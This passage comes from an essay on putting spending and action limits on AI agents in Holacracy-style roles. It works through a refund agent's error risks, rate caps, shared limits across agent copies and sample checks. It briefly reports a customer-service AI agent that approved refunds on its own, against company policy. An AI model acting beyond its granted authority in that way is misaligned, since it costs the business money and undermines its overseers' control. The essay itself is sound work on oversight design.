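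The formula fails here because it treats each claim as a separate risk. If the agent made unrelated errors on 2% of 3,000 claims, the shop would lose about $2,400. If there were instead a 2% chance that the agent had misread the rule for all of them, the average loss would be the same, but the shop would lose either nothing or $120,000. In that case, a question about the first claim could prevent the errors on all the others. With a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, asking would save an average of $2,160 and cost $2. An agent should therefore ask about the first few claims of any new kind, however small they are.

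But the agent may not recognise a new kind of claim. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that a drinks maker's AI system didn't recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of extra units. It also quotes an IBM vice-president on a customer service agent that approved refunds by itself, against company policy.

The limits on totals work even if nobody recognises the error. The daily limit would stop the refund agent after 50 payments of $40, so the shop would lose $2,000 instead of $120,000. With only a daily limit, the agent could spend the $2,000 in a minute. If it were also limited to ten payments an hour, the money would last five hours, and if Ines noticed after two, the shop would lose $800. Tallam applies a similar limit to a calendar assistant, which may cancel any one meeting but must refer a plan to cancel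 more than a set number to a person.

A Holacracy role has no built-in limit on total spending, and an organisation can authorise spending without adding one. Under HolacracyOne's 2016 policy, people could spend less than $20 without announcing it first. An agent with the same freedom could make 3,000 payments of $19 and spend $57,000. HolacracyOne had little reason to worry about this, since few employees would have the time or the nerve to do it. A circle could add a limit on the total as a policy.

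The limit has to apply to the role, not to each copy of the agent. If the shop ran ten copies, each with its own $2,000 limit, it could lose $20,000 in a day. Holacracy already separates a role from whoever fills it, so the shop can attach one limit to the role and have the payment tool count every copy's payments towards it.

Sometimes the limit will block genuine refunds. If a warehouse dropped a pallet and 200 customers received broken $80 lamps, the agent could pay only 25 of them that day. Ines could raise the limit, but she should check a sample of the claims first. If all 20 claims in a sample were wrong, even a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of errors would have about a 95% chance of noticing at least one, provided the checks were independent. They wouldn't be if Ines had misread the policy the same way as the agent, so someone else should check a few claims too.

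A slow error can stay below all of these limits. If the agent paid $5 too much on each of 30 refunds a day, the shop would lose almost $55,000 in a year without reaching $2,000 in a day. The role's weekly check is meant to catch such errors, but it would work only if Ines recalculated some of the payments herself.
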